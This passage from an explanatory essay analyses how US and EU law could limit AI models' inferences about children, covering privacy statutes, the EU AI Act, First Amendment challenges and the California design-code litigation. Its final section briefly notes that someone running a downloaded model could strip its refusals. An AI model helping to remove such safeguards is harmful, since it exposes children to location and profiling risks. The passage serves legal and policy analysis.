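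The cases may also end without any ruling, as the states' case against Meta did. A settlement can include terms that no court would have imposed. Kurbo's owner agreed in its settlement with the FTC to destroy its models, and the states could similarly insist that OpenAI treat facts inferred about minors like the data minors type in, and delete both. That might be the quickest way to impose a written limit on inference by a large developer, but it would bind only that company and leave the law's meaning as uncertain as before.

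## Could a law limit the inference itself, and would US courts uphold it?

A settlement would bind only OpenAI, but a legislature could impose the same limit on every company. Several laws already mention inferences or forbid particular kinds. Lawmakers wrote them with advertisers, employers and face recognition firms in mind, not chatbots that can guess a nine-year-old's school from a photograph.

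### Laws that already name inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, has the broadest wording. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws from other information "to create a profile about a consumer", such as their preferences, behaviour and abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that people can demand to see these inferences even if the business drew them from public records or bought the underlying facts. Under COPPA, by contrast, coverage depends on the source of the information.

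The act also protects Californians who aren't a company's customers. If the girl at the school gate lives in California and a photo-album company saves the label "about nine, probably has asthma" in a profile of her, her parents can ask to see it. A single answer to her uncle would probably fall outside the act, because the company hasn't used the guess to build a profile. The right to delete is narrower than the right to see, because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to delete its own guesses.

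Another clause comes closer to regulating the inference itself. Californians can tell a business to use their sensitive information, such as health data or precise location, only for limited purposes like providing the service they asked for. This right applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about them, and the business may keep making those inferences until they make the request.

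Illinois regulates the collection of biometric data, a step that can come before an inference. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 if the company doesn't. The act exempts photographs, but courts have applied it to the face templates that companies make from them.

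In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted that the act protects people who never used the service. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends uploaded pictures of him and Facebook's software converted his face into a string of numbers. The court still ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta, because the numbers could not identify him. By the same reasoning, if a company made a template that could recognise the girl in her uncle's photograph, it would need her parents' consent. But the act wouldn't stop a model from using her age, which fits millions of children, or the crest and the inhaler, which aren't biometric.

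Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face-search service for the police. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under the Illinois act in 2020, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the US. The case shows that a state law can restrict a company that scraped pictures of people it never dealt with. But a developer that trains a general-purpose model on the same pictures could avoid the act if it makes no faceprints.

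Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of inference outright. The bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

| What the AI Act bans | What it would mean for the school-gate photograph |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions in workplaces and education from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | The school may not use a model to judge from the girl's face whether she is unhappy |
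| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | A company may not infer her religion from her face, but her age, school and health are not on the list |
| Exploiting people's vulnerability due to age so as to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm | A chatbot may not use a guess at her age to push her into something dangerous, but the guess alone is lawful |
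| Scraping faces indiscriminately to build face recognition databases | A crawler may not take her picture for that purpose, but may take it to train a general model |

These bans affect a general-purpose model even less than the table suggests. A provider breaks the ban on inferring emotions by selling a system for that purpose, and nobody sells a general chatbot that way. A school that used the chatbot to read pupils' faces would itself break the ban. The European Commission's guidelines exclude inferences from written text, because text isn't biometric data, so the ban still allows a homework chatbot to infer from a girl's messages that she is miserable. The Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to private, non-professional use, so they don't cover the uncle or, usually, the stranger with a laptop.

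### Proposals for a broader limit

The best-known proposal is *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford. They argued that European data protection law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

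The right would work well against a company that chose what to infer. An insurer that scanned family photographs to find asthmatic children would have to justify using the photographs that way, and would probably fail. The right fits a general-purpose model less easily, because users ask the questions and the company can't justify every answer in advance. The company could still justify whole categories of inference, such as estimating the age of someone in a photograph. Only the requirement that an inference be acceptable in principle would protect the girl from a correct guess at her school, because a correct guess would pass an accuracy test.

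A legislature could instead limit what companies do with inferred facts. It might forbid anyone to use health information inferred from a child's photograph for insurance, advertising or school admissions, regardless of who supplied the photograph. Nobody would have to prove that the information came from the child, which avoids the problem that defeats most claims under COPPA. The Senate's version of COPPA 2.0 contains one such limit, a ban on advertising targeted at individual children and teenagers. But a ban on certain uses would not cover an answer that the company gives its user and does not store.

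A third proposal would require developers to test models before release. The UK Children's Code arguably already expects providers to test what their models infer about children, but only for services that children are likely to use. A law could extend this duty to all developers and require them to publish the results. It could even cover developers that publish their models' weights, since they would have to test the models before anyone could download them.

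US lawmakers have concentrated on other risks. The CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill, covers teenagers' access to AI. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill would impose the same arrangements on all families. Rules about access don't protect a child when an adult supplies the child's picture. The first state laws on companion chatbots, which took effect in New York in November 2025 and California in January 2026, require providers to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. To respond reliably, a provider has to infer something about the user's state of mind, so a general ban on inferring children's health would need an exception for emergencies.

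### The free-speech objection

In the US, any of these rules would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. If a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. A law that regulates only conduct may escape both. The main question is therefore whether drawing an inference, storing it or telling someone about it counts as speech.

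Three Supreme Court decisions help the companies:

- ***Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).** Vermont stopped pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Others, including researchers, could still use the records. The Court struck the law down because it burdened particular speakers and a particular kind of message.
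- ***Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).** California could not ban the sale of violent video games to minors. Children have free-speech rights too, and the Court said a state has no "free-floating power" to restrict the ideas they encounter.
- ***Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).** A platform that selects and arranges other people's posts is exercising editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects.

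ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, argues from *Sorrell* that a company may use lawfully obtained data to choose what to show people and to target advertising. On that view, a rule against inferring a child's interests from her own messages would restrict the company's speech. CCIA's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) warns that limits on profiling would prevent services from recommending any content to people under 18. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) extends *Brown* and *Moody* to language models and treats a developer's decisions about how a model should answer as editing. The article attacks an FTC proposal on chatbot accuracy, but a developer could make the same argument against a privacy rule on what its model may say about a child.

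In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that when a company hands decisions to an AI system, the link to human expression may become too weak for full First Amendment protection. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that decision. Even if a model has no free-speech rights, its users have a right to receive information, which the uncle could rely on when he asks a question.

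*Moody* also helps the states by making it harder to challenge a whole law before it takes effect. Anyone bringing such a "facial" challenge must identify everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the valid ones. California's design code has survived in part for this reason.

### The case over California's design code

California's legislature unanimously passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, modelling it on the UK code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect. The case has gone twice to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

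In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole act. She held that the limits on collecting, selling and profiling with children's data regulated speech because, like the law in *Sorrell*, they restricted the availability and use of information. According to Techdirt's *Court Says California's Age Appropriate Design Code Is Unconstitutional*, she accepted that *Sorrell* gives nobody a general right to collect data, but considered this separate from whether the law restricted speech. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office argued on appeal that *Sorrell* does not require such strict review of rules on data collection and use.

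On appeal, the Ninth Circuit avoided most of that dispute. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), it upheld the block only on the risk reports and the provisions tied to them. Before offering a new feature, a business had to report whether it might expose children to harmful content, contacts or conduct, and plan how to reduce the risk. The judges held that this forced businesses to express opinions and act as censors for the state, and that keeping the reports confidential made no difference. They sent the challenge to the rest of the act back to the lower court because nobody had done the analysis that *Moody* requires.

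The ruling worried privacy lawyers outside California. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) notes that 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws at the time also required assessments of high-risk data use. Most of those requirements concern how companies handle data rather than what content people see, which makes them easier to defend. The same distinction matters for a duty to test models. A developer disclosing how often its model names a child's school would report a measurement, whereas California asked businesses to judge what might harm a child.

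Freeman blocked the whole act again in March 2025. She held that whether the act covered a business depended on its content, because the test included factors such as cartoons, music and celebrities who appeal to children (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Every duty in the act therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Because the two sides' experts contradicted each other, Freeman found that the state had not proved that being online harms children in a way the act would fix.

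She also examined the disputed provisions one by one. The free-speech challenge to the limits on data use failed because NetChoice had attacked them only where businesses use personal information to publish content, a category Freeman thought too unclear to rule on. But she found the limits too vague, because a business could not tell what would be "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being or in "the best interests of children". A vague law is unconstitutional because people can't know what it forbids and officials can enforce it as they please.

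In the latest appeal decision, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (12 March 2026), the Ninth Circuit reversed Freeman on the coverage test. A business can come within the act simply because many children use it, whatever its content. The state gave ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps as examples, and NetChoice had not shown how the act would affect them. The judges also lifted the block on the requirement to estimate users' ages, partly because a business can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children.

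The judges, however, kept the limits on data use blocked and agreed that those limits were vague. The state had offered clear examples of harm, such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser, but the judges asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. California's family courts also use a "best interests" test, but they apply it to one child with a known history, while a business would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

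| Duty in the California act | September 2023 | August 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report risks to children | Blocked as a restriction on speech | Still blocked | Still blocked | Still blocked |
| Limit profiling and other uses of data | Blocked as a restriction on speech | Block lifted | Blocked as vague | Still blocked as vague |
| Set defaults to high privacy | Blocked as a restriction on speech | Block lifted | Blocked with the whole act | Block lifted |
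| Estimate ages or protect everyone | Blocked as a restriction on speech | Block lifted | Blocked as a restriction on speech | Block lifted |

The limit on profiling is the closest of these duties to a rule on inference. The act forbids a business to profile a child by default unless it has safeguards and either needs the profile for the service the child is using or can show a compelling reason that profiling is in children's best interests. Only the best-interests exception caused the trouble. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that the phrase about best interests appears only in exceptions, so legislators could delete it and keep the main rules. EPIC filed a brief supporting the state and so has an interest in this reading, but the text supports it. Deleting the phrase would make the rule stricter, because companies would lose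 an exception.

The duty to set high-privacy defaults is in a stronger legal position but could still be challenged. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists it among the duties the ruling revived, and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* treats it as enforceable. But a business may use a different setting if that is in the best interests of children, and NetChoice could object that this exception is as vague as the others.

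The act may not protect any children soon. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the district court still has to reconsider age estimation and whether the rest of the act can operate without the parts that remain blocked. One of those parts gave companies 90 days to correct a violation, and NetChoice says the legislature would not have passed the act without that provision. Holland & Knight says California agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case and might do so again.

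A chatbot company could also challenge the act only as it applies to its own product. NetChoice lost on the coverage test partly because the act covers payment and ride-hailing apps as well as publishers. OpenAI or Anthropic would not have that difficulty, since nearly everything a chatbot does for its users involves producing words or pictures. The March decision is therefore less reassuring to states about chatbots than about online services in general.

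### Other states' codes

Maryland's governor signed a design code in May 2024, and it took effect that October. Elvy (2024), in *Age-Appropriate Design Code Mandates*, notes that the code doesn't expressly require age estimation and suggests that legislators left this out to avoid California's constitutional problems. They kept risk assessments and the phrase "best interests of children", but defined the phrase by listing harms such as serious emotional distress and highly offensive intrusions on privacy. NetChoice sued in February 2025. Maryland is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its judges don't have to follow the California decisions.

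Nebraska and Vermont passed their codes in 2025, after the dispute over risk reports. Nebraska's took effect in January 2026, and Vermont's takes effect in January 2027. According to EPIC, these codes and a newer one in South Carolina do not use the terms that caused California's limits on data use to fail in court. NetChoice would therefore struggle to use the March ruling to challenge them.

Vermont's code offers the most to a parent worried about inference. It counts inferred facts as personal data and bars companies from keeping data that a feature doesn't need. EPIC's model bill does both, and took the second rule from Vermont. Under that rule, a chatbot could adjust an explanation to a pupil's probable age but could not save its guesses about her family. A company can work out what this rule requires far more easily than what is good for all children.

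Like the UK code, these codes mostly protect minors who use a service, so they would do little for the girl in her uncle's photograph.

Courts have recently become more willing to accept laws that protect children online. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states ruled in favour of Ohio's law on minors' use of social media, a decision that Techdirt's *Netchoice stories* attributes to moral panic. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, sees the California rulings as a guide for legislators. The difference between the two accounts is unsurprising, since Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which supported the state in court.

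### Is drawing an inference conduct?

The best precedent for treating inference as conduct is the Clearview litigation. Clearview argued that it was only collecting and analysing public photographs, as a journalist or researcher might. In August 2021 an Illinois judge, Pamela McLean Meyerson, refused to dismiss the case. She treated making faceprints as a mixture of speech and conduct, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that the consent requirement went no further than Illinois needed to protect privacy. Clearview could still express opinions about the people in the photographs, but it needed their consent to make faceprints of them.

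A company that builds a profile of a child does something similar when it converts her messages or photographs into new data, usually without publishing anything. The argument that this is conduct rather than speech is weaker when the model tells a user what it has inferred, because the inference is then part of a statement the user wants to hear. Meyerson's decision also doesn't bind other courts, and Clearview settled before an appeal.

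A dispute over another California law supports the same distinction. The state forbids social media companies to show children personalised "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent, and the Ninth Circuit largely upheld the law in September 2025. In August 2026 a judge again refused to block it, denying a request from Meta, Google and TikTok (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge called a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests, not speech by the company. A feed algorithm infers what a child will find interesting, so on this reasoning a state can restrict at least some uses of inferences about children. But a chatbot also composes its own answers, and a developer could say that it trained the model to answer in a particular way.

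Privacy advocates also object that the companies' argument would threaten too many other laws. In *Judge in California Age-Appropriate Design Code Case Gets the First Amendment Wrong*, published on EPIC's website, Iorio (2025) wrote that Freeman's reasoning would cast doubt on every law that gives children special protection online, including COPPA. COPPA's test for child-directed services also considers cartoons and music. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected that part of Freeman's reasoning, but it did not rule out strict scrutiny for factors of this kind.

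Rules on default settings are the easiest to defend as regulating conduct, because a default doesn't stop a company from saying anything or a user from asking for anything. The Ninth Circuit observed in its 2026 decision that a business that doesn't want to estimate ages may publish whatever it likes, as long as it gives all users the privacy protections by default. EPIC's model bill similarly regulates how a product works and excludes the media it shows and its moderation policies. EPIC also advises legislators not to exempt particular industries, because companies would use the exemptions to argue that the law favours some speakers over others, which was the problem with Vermont's law in *Sorrell*.

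### The most defensible rule

These arguments suggest that a law is most likely to survive a court challenge if it regulates what a company stores and how it sets up its product, applies to all businesses, and uses terms an engineer could follow.

| Possible rule | Main constitutional weakness | Would it help the girl in her uncle's photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| A company may not keep or reuse inferences about a child beyond what the requested feature needs | *Sorrell*, if the rule singles out certain companies or purposes | Partly, because no record would remain, but the uncle would still get his answer |
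| Inferring identity, location or health is off until the user turns it on | Few, since the user keeps the choice | Only if the default also applies to adults, and the uncle could change it |
| Developers must test what models infer about children and publish the results | Compelled speech, if the report must give opinions about harm | Indirectly, by showing which models are riskiest |
| A model may not tell users where an unknown child lives or goes to school | Strict scrutiny, because it forbids a statement for its content | Yes |

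A limit on keeping and reusing inferences looks like the most defensible rule that would have a real effect. It resembles the retention and purpose limits that companies already follow for other data, and it doesn't restrict the conversation itself. A default against inferring sensitive facts would be a sensible addition. Neither rule would prevent the uncle, or a stranger with an account, from learning where the girl goes to school. The rules most likely to survive in court would therefore protect children mainly from companies and hardly at all from other users.

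A ban on telling users where a child can be found would protect children best, and it has some chance of surviving in court. New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, police officers and their families have their home addresses removed from websites, and in 2024 a federal judge rejected a facial challenge to it. A state could make its own ban similarly narrow, covering only the home, school or current whereabouts of a child the user has not shown to be their own, with exceptions for emergencies and police work. The state would still have to show that the danger is real and that milder measures would not be enough. Companies would point out that some models already refuse such questions without a law.

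A state would currently have little evidence to offer. Researchers have measured how well models locate street scenes and adults' pictures, but not how well they locate children at school, and California lost in 2025 partly because its evidence of harm was disputed. A duty to test models would produce the missing figures. A legislature might therefore do better to require factual testing and limit storage now, and consider a narrow ban on certain answers once it can show how often models give them.

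### Models that anyone can run

The rules on storage, defaults and answers would not restrain a stranger who runs a downloaded model on his own laptop. The California design code applies only to businesses that collect consumers' personal information, and the stranger isn't a business. He could also get around a law requiring developers to train their models to refuse, by removing the refusals from his copy.

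A testing duty would apply to the developer once, before it publishes a model. The results might persuade it to keep the model on its own servers or remove some of its skills. But a law against publishing any model that can work out a child's school would ban nearly every capable multimodal model, because the same general knowledge lets a model describe a street to a blind user. Developers abroad could ignore the ban. American courts have treated published source code as speech since the 1990s. They haven't settled whether model weights deserve the same protection, but a ban on publishing them would lead to a lawsuit.

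Legislators can reach the stranger himself only through laws against stalking, harassment, and publishing a child's whereabouts to hurt her. These laws raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on a model's answers because they depend on his intention or the harm he causes, but they apply only after he has acted on the inference.
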